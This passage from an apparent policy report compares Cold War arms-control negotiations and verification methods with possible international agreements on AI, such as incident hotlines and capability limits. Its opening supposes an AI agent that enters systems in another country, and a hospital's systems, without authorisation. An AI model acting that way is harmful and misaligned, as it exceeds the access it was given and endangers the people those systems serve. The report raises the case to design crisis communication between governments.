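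China's hardest problem is deciding whether to believe the message. An American government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so a bare denial doesn't help Beijing distinguish between the two. A message with details that Chinese officials can check may help more. It could list other systems that the agent entered, including several in the United States and one in China that Chinese investigators had missed. If the officials initially think an accident and an attack equally likely, and judge such a message four times as likely after an accident as during an attack, the probability of an accident rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

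Suppose the same thing happens during a confrontation over Taiwan, when the officials initially think an attack is four times as likely as an accident. The same message brings them only to even odds. The channel is therefore least persuasive when a mistake would be most dangerous. A history of honest reports about smaller incidents, which Chinese investigators could have checked against their own records, would help. Stopping the agent at a time announced in advance would also help, because it would end the harm and show that the senders could control the agent, though it would not prove that the intrusion was an accident.

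The reverse case is different because anyone can download many of the best Chinese models. An agent that enters a hospital's computer systems in Ohio might be running a Chinese model on a server in a third country, for a user whom nobody in China has heard of. The developer would have no records of it, and Beijing would have nothing to report. Washington would have to ask, and China might truthfully answer that it did not know. The channel should therefore allow each side to ask questions as well as report its own incidents, as the accidents agreement of 1971 did.

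A channel between two governments would not help a hospital in Kenya or Britain. On 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for crisis hotlines between the West and China, Wickham reported in *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger*.

Nuclear power offers a precedent for crisis communication among many countries. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout before Moscow had announced the accident. Five months later, IAEA members adopted a convention that requires states to notify the agency and the countries at risk of any accident whose radiation may cross a border. An international AI body could pass on incident reports in the same way. It would need duty officers and an up-to-date list of contacts in each country, but not inspectors or the power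 to limit anyone's models.

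## Negotiating under time pressure

Governments adopted the accident convention within five months of Chernobyl because it mainly required them to share information. Agreements to limit nuclear weapons took six to ten years from the first proposal to signature.

Negotiators can be short of time for three reasons. In a crisis, war or an accident may be days away, so leaders need a quick understanding and leave the details for later. A political deadline, such as a summit or the expiry of an earlier deal, forces officials to settle or explain why they haven't. Technological change is slower, but nobody can postpone it. While diplomats argue about one weapon, engineers may build another that the draft doesn't cover or find a new way to cheat. Negotiators faced all three in the nuclear test ban talks of 1958 to 1963.

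### The Conference of Experts

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. One American test in 1954 reached 15 megatons, nearly twice the expected force, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the negotiations that followed through 65 declassified American documents. President Eisenhower wanted to show the world that Americans were not "warmongers", but senior Pentagon officials and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to keep testing to stay ahead.

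On 31 March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it was stopping its nuclear tests. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, did not immediately do the same. They agreed with Khrushchev that scientists should first work out whether violations could be detected, and a Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August.

Underground explosions were the hardest to police because they shake the ground much as earthquakes do. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's CIA account of the conference, describes how the two sides settled on a monitoring network. To identify explosions as small as one kiloton, the Western scientists wanted about 650 monitoring posts and the Soviet scientists wanted 100. The West then suggested aiming for five kilotons, which reduced its figure to 160 to 170 and brought the Soviet figure to 130. Near the end of the conference, the Soviet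 delegation accepted the Western number. The network would have included 15 to 20 posts in the Soviet Union, each with at least 30 staff.

The Soviet delegation also agreed that inspectors could visit the sites of unexplained tremors, and even that foreign observers could fly on Soviet aircraft collecting air samples over Soviet territory. Scoville concluded that Moscow was not planning to test in secret, because it had pressed for a more sensitive detection network than the West wanted. He predicted that it would openly abandon a ban rather than risk being caught breaking one.

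The scientists did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when an inspection was necessary. Negotiators spent much of the next three years on these political questions.

### The moratorium and the miscounted earthquakes

The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two powers did the same. Talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, after all three had rushed through a last series of tests.

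The experts' agreement soon came into question. American scientists analysed data from underground tests in Nevada that autumn and concluded that explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva report had assumed. The United States announced this in January 1959. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles expected the Soviets to see it as a breach of faith, and their negotiators refused to reopen the technical questions.

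The new analysis was wrong because the air force office responsible had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists challenged the figures and some air force scientists had doubts too, but the work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years. In the meantime, the analysis shaped American policy. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that inspectors would have to visit about 1,715 sites a year to have a reasonable chance of catching small tests. Albert Latter of RAND had also calculated that a bomb exploded in a huge underground cavity would shake the ground far less. Officials doubted that anyone would dig a cavity of a million cubic metres to hide a ten-kiloton test, but they could not rule it out.

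The United States responded in February 1960 with a narrower proposal, which would ban tests in the air, under water and at high altitude, along with underground tests above about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted on condition that nobody carried out smaller tests while scientists studied how to detect them. The leaders planned to settle the number of inspections and the length of this pause at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed.

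Eisenhower had let the formal moratorium lapse at the end of 1959, but the pause continued voluntarily until the Berlin crisis of 1961. At the end of August the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, breaking the moratorium openly, as Scoville had predicted. Its first explosion followed almost at once. Kennedy resumed underground tests two weeks later. In October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest in history. Kennedy resumed atmospheric tests in April 1962.

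The moratorium had stopped American, British and Soviet testing for almost three years without any inspectors. But no government had a legal duty to continue it, and any of them could prepare new tests while the others waited. The first Soviet explosion came so soon after the moratorium ended that it suggests the Soviet Union had done this.

### Twenty inspections or three

In July 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its territory. The United States and Britain wanted about 20, a fifth of the unexplained tremors they expected above their proposed threshold. They lowered their demand to as few as 12 in 1961 and to between eight and ten by the end of 1962. Moscow withdrew its offer in late 1961, then a year later offered two or three inspections.

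The chance of catching a secret test depended on both the number of inspections and the number of suspicious tremors. Suppose that 100 suspicious tremors occur in a year and ten are secret tests. If inspectors choose sites at random and recognise any test site they visit, twenty visits would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one test, compared with 27 per cent for three visits. But if only 40 tremors looked suspicious, including the same ten tests, three visits would have a 59 per cent chance. Part of the disagreement therefore came from the inflated earthquake count.

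By July 1962 an American research programme, Project Vela, had found fewer tremors that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than officials had believed there were. This allowed Washington to ask for fewer inspections, but Soviet negotiators cited the same findings as proof that inspections were unnecessary.

A misunderstanding then made things worse. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections, believing that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered between two and four. He then learned that the Americans denied making this offer. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a State Department account, says that Dean's aide supported him. But no American record exists of the conversation that Khrushchev cited.

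In January 1963 Kennedy privately authorised his negotiators to settle for five inspections a year, which left a gap of only two or three. Soviet negotiators would not move, and Khrushchev told the British ambassador in March that he would not add a single one. He suspected that inspectors would be spies, and he was partly right about American motives, since Eisenhower had valued inspection as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. Kennedy had little room to concede more, because the military chiefs and conservatives in Congress already thought his terms too soft. Even if the two sides had agreed on a number, they would probably have gone on to dispute how inspections would work.

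### Ten days in Moscow

The Cuban missile crisis made Kennedy and Khrushchev more interested in a test ban, but it did not resolve the inspection dispute. Progress came from private letters that they and Macmillan exchanged in spring 1963. Khrushchev accepted a proposal that senior American and British envoys come to Moscow, and Kennedy announced the talks in a speech at American University on 10 June. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere. According to the Office of the Historian's *328. Editorial Note*, Khrushchev later called the speech the best statement by any president since Roosevelt.

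On 2 July Khrushchev proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which would avoid the argument about inspections. The United States and Britain had offered similar bans since 1959 and had presented a full draft in August 1962. It is hard to know how far Kennedy's speech changed Khrushchev's mind, because the Soviet quarrel with China was also getting worse. Averell Harriman, the American envoy, believed that Khrushchev wanted a treaty that would isolate Beijing.

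The talks opened on 15 July. Harriman and his British counterpart, Lord Hailsham, first raised a comprehensive ban, but Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. When they offered safeguards against spying, he compared this to a cat promising to eat only the mice and leave the bacon. The negotiators then turned to the limited ban and settled the text in ten days.

Both sides dropped demands that would have slowed the talks. The United States gave up a clause permitting peaceful nuclear explosions, and in return the Soviet Union accepted a right to withdraw, which Washington needed to get the treaty through the Senate. Moscow also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two military alliances but settled for a mention of it in the final communiqué. The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it entered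 into force on 10 October.

Leaving underground tests out of the ban made inspection unnecessary, because each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere, in space and underwater from outside the other's territory. American acoustic sensors had picked up the first Soviet test of September 1961 almost as soon as it happened.

### What the underground exception cost

Both superpowers carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. The treaty therefore did little to slow the development of new warheads. Burr and Montford argue that it even helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. To win the support of the American military chiefs, Kennedy had to promise continued testing and better monitoring. The United States also kept ships, aircraft and laboratories ready to resume atmospheric tests at short notice until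 1993.

The treaty also did not stop the spread of nuclear weapons, although stopping it had been one of Kennedy's main reasons for wanting a ban. China and France refused to sign, and China followed its first test with another 22 in the atmosphere by 1980.

The treaty did greatly reduce radioactive fallout. A 2001 US government study tentatively estimated that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. But by ending the most visible harm, the treaty probably weakened public pressure for a complete ban. Governments did not sign one until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

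Negotiators still had good reason to accept the limited ban in 1963. They had spent nearly five years on the comprehensive version, and Khrushchev had just rejected all inspections. Holding out would probably have led to more atmospheric tests without a better treaty.

### SALT I and the back channel

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) took nearly six years to begin. In January 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union explore a verified freeze on their long-range missiles and missile defences, according to Russian Life (2007). The Soviet Union began building defences around Moscow, the United States planned its own, and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 delayed the talks. They opened in Helsinki in November 1969.

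The two sides then disagreed about what to limit first. Moscow wanted a treaty on missile defence alone, while Washington also wanted to stop the Soviet build-up of intercontinental missiles. The issues were connected because a country that expects its rival to shoot down some of its missiles has a reason to build more.

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, tried to break the deadlock through the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. In a private meeting on 9 January 1971, Kissinger offered to negotiate a treaty on missile defence if the Soviet Union would stop starting new intercontinental missiles while talks on offensive weapons continued. According to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, he and Nixon kept this from senior American security officials to bypass the usual arguments between departments.

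Gerard Smith, who led the official American delegation, was among those left out. In May 1971 his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, began discussing Kissinger's offer with him during a boat trip. Smith had never heard of the offer. Kissinger complained to Dobrynin that their channel was not working properly, according to a transcript in the Office of the Historian's *155. Editorial Note*. On 19 May Kissinger finally told Smith the whole story over breakfast, shortly before the two governments announced the deal.

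The back channel produced an understanding in about four months, after the delegations had failed to reach one in more than a year. But it kept the specialists from checking the terms. The understanding did not settle whether the freeze covered missiles on submarines, and the two sides had to bargain over this again in 1972.

Nixon's visit to Moscow in May 1972 set the deadline for two arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The delegations in Helsinki finished the texts on 26 May, the day that Nixon and Brezhnev signed them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two missile defence sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The two countries never agreed on what counted as a heavy missile. The United States recorded its own definition,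 and the Soviet Union later deployed a missile larger than that definition allowed. The summit made it harder for Nixon to hold out for a shared definition, though more time might not have helped, since the Soviet Union had refused to accept one.

The most serious omission was a limit on multiple warheads. By 1972 the United States was deploying missiles that could each send several warheads to different targets. In 1970 the two governments had exchanged proposals for a ban, but on terms that didn't suit each other. Washington insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union, and Moscow wanted to allow testing, which would have let it catch up. The Interim Agreement therefore limited the number of launchers but not the number of warheads they carried. By 1975 the United States had 1,650 warheads on 550 Minuteman III missiles. The Soviet Union followed with missiles that carried up to ten each.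 Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of multiple warheads.

In *Special SALT Briefing Notes (1972)*, White House officials warned that critics of both agreements would complain that nothing had been done to reduce the offensive threat. The critics were right about the number of warheads. But the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty removed one reason to build still more, and it stayed in force for three decades, until the United States withdrew in 2002. The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, as its foreign minister admitted in 1989.

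### How the methods worked and failed

Narrowing an agreement saves the most time when the parties can drop the issue that divides them and still achieve something. But they may drop whatever is hardest to check, which may also be what matters most. Negotiators can judge a narrower agreement by how easily a government could get the same advantage another way. Governments replaced atmospheric tests with underground ones at a somewhat higher cost, and added warheads instead of launchers. Similarly, an AI agreement that limited very large training runs would achieve little if developers could get similar models by using the same computing power in other ways.

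Technical groups can agree where diplomats cannot, as the scientists in Geneva did in seven weeks. But a finding becomes hard to correct once governments have built negotiating positions on it. When scientists met again in late 1959, Soviet experts accepted in private that a cavity could muffle an explosion but denied it in public, according to a letter by the American adviser Harold Brown. Such a group needs access to the raw data and an agreed way to revise its conclusions. In 1969, Nixon's government instead set up its own Verification Panel to work out what it could monitor before it negotiated. The panel met nearly 50 times and gave the American side a common technical basis, but it could not correct a Soviet misunderstanding.

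Interim limits give the parties time to negotiate a fuller agreement, if they use it. The SALT I freeze on missile launchers lasted longer than the moratorium on nuclear tests, partly because it was a signed agreement with numerical limits that each side could check by satellite. It expired in October 1977, but the American and Soviet governments said they would continue to respect it. They signed a successor, SALT II, in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. A temporary limit can also favour whichever side is ahead in the technology it leaves out.

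A unilateral step takes no negotiating time. Kennedy's 1963 pledge not to test in the atmosphere was easy to make, because the United States had finished its atmospheric tests the previous November, and easy for Khrushchev to match. The Soviet testing halt of March 1958 put Washington under great pressure to respond, although many American officials saw it as propaganda. Such offers can also fail. In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. A unilateral step seems to work when the rival already wants an agreement and needs an excuse to act.

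Crises had mixed effects on the test ban negotiations. The Cuban missile crisis helped them, but the U-2 incident and the Berlin crisis each set them back. An AI accident could likewise lead to an agreement or end the talks.

### Nuclear negotiations at the speed of AI

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Dividing the length of each nuclear negotiation in months by 3.6 gives the number of times that time horizons would have doubled during it at this rate.

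| Agreement | First proposed | Signed | In force | Months from proposal to signature | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | April 1962 | June 1963 | June 1963 | 14 | 3.9 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | May 1955 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 99 | 27.5 |
| Outer Space Treaty | September 1960 | January 1967 | October 1967 | 76 | 21.1 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 117 | 32.5 |
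| SALT I agreements | January 1964 | May 1972 | October 1972 | 100 | 27.8 |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 73 | 20.3 |
| START | May 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 110 | 30.6 |

The starting dates involve some judgement. Each marks when a government first publicly proposed the main idea, often in a different form from the one states eventually signed. For the test ban, counting instead from the Western offer of a limited ban in April 1959 would give 14.4 doublings, and counting from the opening of the Moscow talks would give about 0.2.

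Kinniment and colleagues put the longest time horizon among public models at about 27 hours. If the trend continued, that horizon would double 3.9 times in the time the hotline took, reaching about 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. It would double 8.3 times in the 30 months of the formal SALT talks, reaching more than four years of work. Over the full history of the test ban it would pass two million years, but extending the trend that far is meaningless.

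Even if negotiations took only two or three years, a treaty based on a detailed description of today's models would probably cover obsolete ones by the time it was finished. Negotiators would also have little time to recover from a mistake like the miscount of earthquakes, which lasted several years.

But time horizons do not measure danger, and they are a poor guide to how well models do ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents succeeded on 46 per cent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore far below 27 hours for this work, although their success rate had doubled since March. Models also do worse on tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom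 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The estimate also depends on the tests. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, and GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55 per cent. A treaty that applied to models above a certain time horizon could therefore have covered a model it had exempted the day before, even though the model had not changed. A country whose developer became bound by the limit in this way might suspect a trick, as Moscow did in January 1959.

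A rule can remain workable as a technology improves if it does not depend on how capable the technology is. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits every nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, whatever its size, so it did not need updating as warheads improved. A duty to report AI incidents, or a ban on letting a model launch nuclear weapons, could also last. Limits on capability or computing power would need regular revision, and the parties would have to agree in advance on who could revise them.

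In most of the years in the table, governments also did little bargaining while they waited for a leader to change his mind, for relations to improve or for a rival to catch up. Once Khrushchev wanted a limited test ban, the negotiators needed only ten days, partly because American and British officials had finished a draft eleven months earlier. Governments could draft AI agreements now, before they are ready to sign them, and have their technical staff keep the drafts up to date.

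## Verifiable commitments in nuclear arms control

Before a government signs a treaty, it has to judge whether it would catch the other side cheating, though it can't expect to catch every violation. When the US Senate was considering the INF Treaty in January 1988, the negotiator Paul Nitze offered the practical standard that the United States should be able to detect any militarily important violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit.

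### The time condition

By this standard, verification is adequate when:

detection time + response time < breakout time

Breakout time is how long a violator needs to turn a breach into an important advantage. Suppose a state would need twelve months to secretly build enough missiles to gain that advantage, and its rival would need six months to respond. The rival must then detect the buildup within the first six months. If its response would take nine months, perhaps because its allies disagree about what to do, it has only three months to detect the buildup.

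Frequent inspections can make up for a low chance of detection in each one. If each inspection has a 20 per cent chance of finding a breach, and the inspections are independent, ten inspections have about an 89 per cent chance of finding it (1 − 0.8^10). But at one inspection a month, the rival in the example has time for only six, which gives a 74 per cent chance. If its response is slow, it has time for only three, which gives 49 per cent.

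If visits are independent, missing the breach once does not make inspectors more likely to miss it again. This assumption fails when one cause defeats every visit, such as a blind spot in the instruments or a hiding place that the treaty bars inspectors from entering. Suppose the violator is equally likely to have used a site that inspectors may visit or one that they may not, and each visit has a 40 per cent chance of finding a breach at a permitted site. One visit then has a 20 per cent chance of success overall. Ten visits have about a 50 per cent chance, and a hundred would do no better. A second method, such as satellite photography, would help more than extra visits.

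Inspectors may also suspect an honest state. If each visit has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, ten visits have about a 40 per cent chance of raising at least one. The superpowers set up a commission in 1972 to discuss such suspicions in private, and the INF Treaty created another.

### Counting from space

National technical means are a state's own satellites, seismographs and other sensors, which it uses to monitor compliance with a treaty from outside the other party's territory. In the SALT I agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's sensors or hinder them by deliberate concealment.

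American satellites repeatedly photographed Soviet missile fields, and analysts compared the pictures. A silo takes months to build, and the digging is hard to hide. Missile submarines were also visible in the shipyard. Analysts kept a running count, compared it with the limit, and passed anything odd to diplomats, who could raise it in the commission.

This method influenced what the superpowers agreed to limit. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) compares SALT I with the missile freeze that the United States proposed in 1964. The freeze would have covered the missiles themselves and required inspections that neither side really wanted. By the time of SALT I, satellites could count silos and submarines, so negotiators limited those instead. Satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried, so under SALT II, once either side had tested a type of missile with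 multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them.

### Lists, visits and destroyed missiles

Satellites alone were not enough to verify compliance with the INF Treaty because it banned missiles on mobile launchers, which crews could move at night. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore combined several kinds of checks.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union began by exchanging lists of their banned missiles and launchers, with their locations, dimensions and weights. After that, a banned missile anywhere else was a violation, whatever explanation its owner gave. In the summer of 1988, inspectors visited the listed sites and recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items, according to an official history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists.

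Each side then destroyed its missiles within three years, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, while the other side's inspectors watched. Inspectors also returned to emptied bases to confirm that the missiles had gone. Each side could revisit listed sites at short notice and needed no particular reason, as Roland Lajoie, who ran the American inspection agency, explained in the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*. International Information Programs, a US government information service, gives the yearly allowance as 20 visits for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five.

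The table shows the inspections each side had carried out by June 1994, excluding those at factory gates. The figures were published by the Federation of American Scientists.

| Purpose | American inspections | Soviet and Russian inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Check the initial lists | 117 | 34 |
| Watch missiles being destroyed | 137 | 109 |
| Confirm that a site had closed | 100 | 27 |
| Visit at short notice | 105 | 105 |

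Both sides used every short-notice visit the treaty allowed, but inspectors could not use these visits to search an unlisted warehouse for secret missiles. The treaty made any hidden missiles less useful by banning flight tests, without which an army gradually loses confidence that its missiles work.

### The gates at Votkinsk

Inspectors also had to make sure that nobody was building new missiles banned by the INF Treaty. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which was banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which was allowed. The two had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railway wagons.

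The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, another part of the official history, describes the arrangements. Up to 30 Americans could watch the gates and patrol the perimeter day and night for up to 13 years, but could not enter the plant. They checked any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Eight times a year they could also choose a canister and look inside.

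If the plant had shipped 80 missiles in a year and one was an SS-20, inspectors opening eight canisters at random would have had a one in ten chance of finding it. If ten were SS-20s, their chance of finding at least one would have been about two in three. The openings were therefore better at deterring a large violation than a small one, which fits Nitze's standard.

The Americans also had an X-ray scanner called CargoScan, which measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage. That stage was 2.87 metres long on an SS-20 and 3.07 on an SS-25. But the scanner was not ready until January 1990, a year and a half after the inspectors arrived, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet officials then complained that it recorded more than agreed, and in March they sent some missiles out of the plant unscanned before the governments settled the dispute.

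### Safeguards on nuclear material

INF inspectors looked for objects many metres long, whereas the IAEA has to detect the loss of a few kilograms of metal or powder from plants that may handle tonnes.

A state under IAEA safeguards first declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of its plants. Plant operators record every delivery, shipment and loss, and the state reports these to the IAEA. Inspectors check the records by counting containers, weighing some and taking samples. Between visits, cameras and seals help show whether anyone has moved material or opened a store. Operators also take a full inventory periodically, and the agency investigates any gap between the inventory and the records.

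The IAEA plans these checks around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses in production. It also sets target times for detecting a diversion, based on how quickly a state could turn the material into metal bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make bomb parts | Target time for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
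| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

If one bomb is an important advantage, the target fails the time condition for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium. A state that had prepared everything else could have the bomb's parts within the month, and other governments would still need time to respond. The target works better for low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further.

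Measurement error also makes verification harder. A large plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel may handle 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, so an error of 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such plants can't rely on the yearly accounts alone and also need cameras, seals and frequent partial inventories.

### Enough openness, but not too much

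More openness would solve many of these problems. If inspectors could go everywhere at once, a state would not have to trust its rival. Coe and Vaynman argue that governments refuse such openness because a rival's inspectors would also learn things that could help the rival win a war.

Their model has one state that could arm in secret and a rival that monitors it. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, the first state keeps its promise when:

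[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a period of secret work succeeds, and d is the chance that the rival detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the rival could offer for compliance, and therefore the most it could take away as punishment. G is the advantage of having the new weapons over being caught without them, and k is the cost of the work. If p is 0.1, S is 5, G is 30 and k is 1, the rival needs a one-in-three chance of detection to deter cheating. If G rises to 45, it needs a two-in-three chance. Imperfect detection can therefore deter cheating, but it must be more reliable when cheating would bring a larger advantage.

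The model also implies an upper limit on openness. If inspectors learn too much about the host's weaknesses, their government may prefer to attack or build up its own forces instead of keeping the agreement. Suppose inspectors need a two-in-three chance of detection, which requires access to every missile base, but the host would be safe only if access were limited enough to reduce that chance to one in two. No level of inspection would then satisfy both governments, even though both would be better off with arms limits.

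The negotiations between the two world wars fit this argument. The great powers limited large warships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily watch the shipyards. They failed to limit armies and air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so France insisted on inspections. Britain refused them, partly because it did not want France to discover how low its military stocks had fallen.

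Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is a harder case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the organisation that guarded him. The same organisation had hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to go there. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. Many American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons.

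Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict between openness and security, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. The claim about inspections is plausible, but the claim about the war assumes that the United States wanted only disarmament, although removing Saddam had been official US policy since 1998.

During the INF negotiations, both sides changed their view of how dangerous inspections were. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. American officials later realised that Soviet inspectors could use the same right to visit plants working on stealth technology, and they settled for narrower access. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders decided that generals who opposed inspections were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. The secrets at risk had changed little, so the theory depends heavily on leaders' opinions,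 which are hard to predict. Vaynman's later book, introduced in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, argues that domestic politics is part of the explanation, because the uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that inspections reveal more secrets when a weapon's production is mixed with other military or commercial work.

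### Hiding everything else

Treaty designers reduced this danger by working out which fact the inspectors needed and hiding as much of the rest as they could. CargoScan measured only one stage of a missile. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, American escorts accompanied the Soviet inspectors at the plant in Utah, in Lajoie's words, "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more".

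At missile bases, inspectors could distinguish SS-20 missiles from SS-25s by their neutron patterns, which differed because an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that could tell them apart with little disruption to the base. The START treaty's inspection rules, which the Federation of American Scientists publishes, let the host cover sensitive objects, so inspectors could count the warheads on a missile without seeing their exact shape.

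An experiment on the Black Sea in July 1989 showed that radiation measurements could detect a nuclear warhead but also risked revealing its design. Scientists from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences met on the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, which had a nuclear-armed cruise missile in a launch tube. An American gamma-ray detector on the tube picked up radiation characteristic of plutonium and uranium-235. A Soviet team detected the warhead's neutrons from a helicopter tens of metres away. But the American detector worked only at close range, and shielding could have blocked much of the radiation. The detector's detailed readings also contained clues to the warhead's design.

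American and Russian laboratories later worked on detectors that would take such readings but show inspectors only a green or red light. The host has to be sure that the device does not store the readings, and the inspector has to be sure that the host has not rigged the light. One solution is to build several identical devices. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes another home to dismantle. The host keeps the one used for the measurement.

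A neutral organisation could instead see everything and report only whether the host was complying. Both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and that no spies had joined it. The American infiltration of inspections in Iraq has probably made that harder for other governments to believe.

### Two failures

The best-known failure of safeguards occurred in Iraq before 1991. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors visited its declared nuclear material about twice a year. They found everything in order, most recently in November 1990. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were building undeclared machines to enrich uranium, some of them at a research centre the inspectors visited. Because inspectors in practice checked only what Iraq had declared, they would probably not have found these machines by making more visits of the same kind.

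Intelligence agencies also missed most of Iraq's nuclear sites. The American target list at the start of the Gulf War included two, and inspectors later found more than 20. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash programme to make a bomb from highly enriched reactor fuel that was under safeguards. It hoped to finish within months, so two inspections a year might not have caught the programme in time, but the war stopped it. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model protocol to widen its inspections. States that accept it must declare more of their activities and give inspectors wider access, including for taking environmental samples.

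The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, had no inspectors. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in an organisation that officially did civilian research, and a satellite could not show whether a fermentation plant was making vaccines or weapons.

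In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. In December 1985 President Reagan listed the Biological Weapons Convention among the agreements that the Soviet Union had violated (quoted in Schneider 2026). A senior Soviet scientist who defected in 1989 provided much stronger evidence, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992. After the Cold War, the United States opposed stronger verification of the convention, largely to protect its own biological defence work. Coe and Vaynman describe the same conflict between verification and secrecy, but in this case the more open country was protecting its secrets.

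Even clear evidence of a violation does not guarantee a timely response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The history of the INF Treaty offers some support for this view. The State Department declared in 2014 that Russia was violating the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, and repeated the finding each year until 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States did not withdraw until 2019, after Russia had deployed the missile. But a quick withdrawal would have freed Russia from the treaty's other limits, and publishing more evidence sooner might have revealed how American intelligence had obtained it.

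### Did checking build trust?

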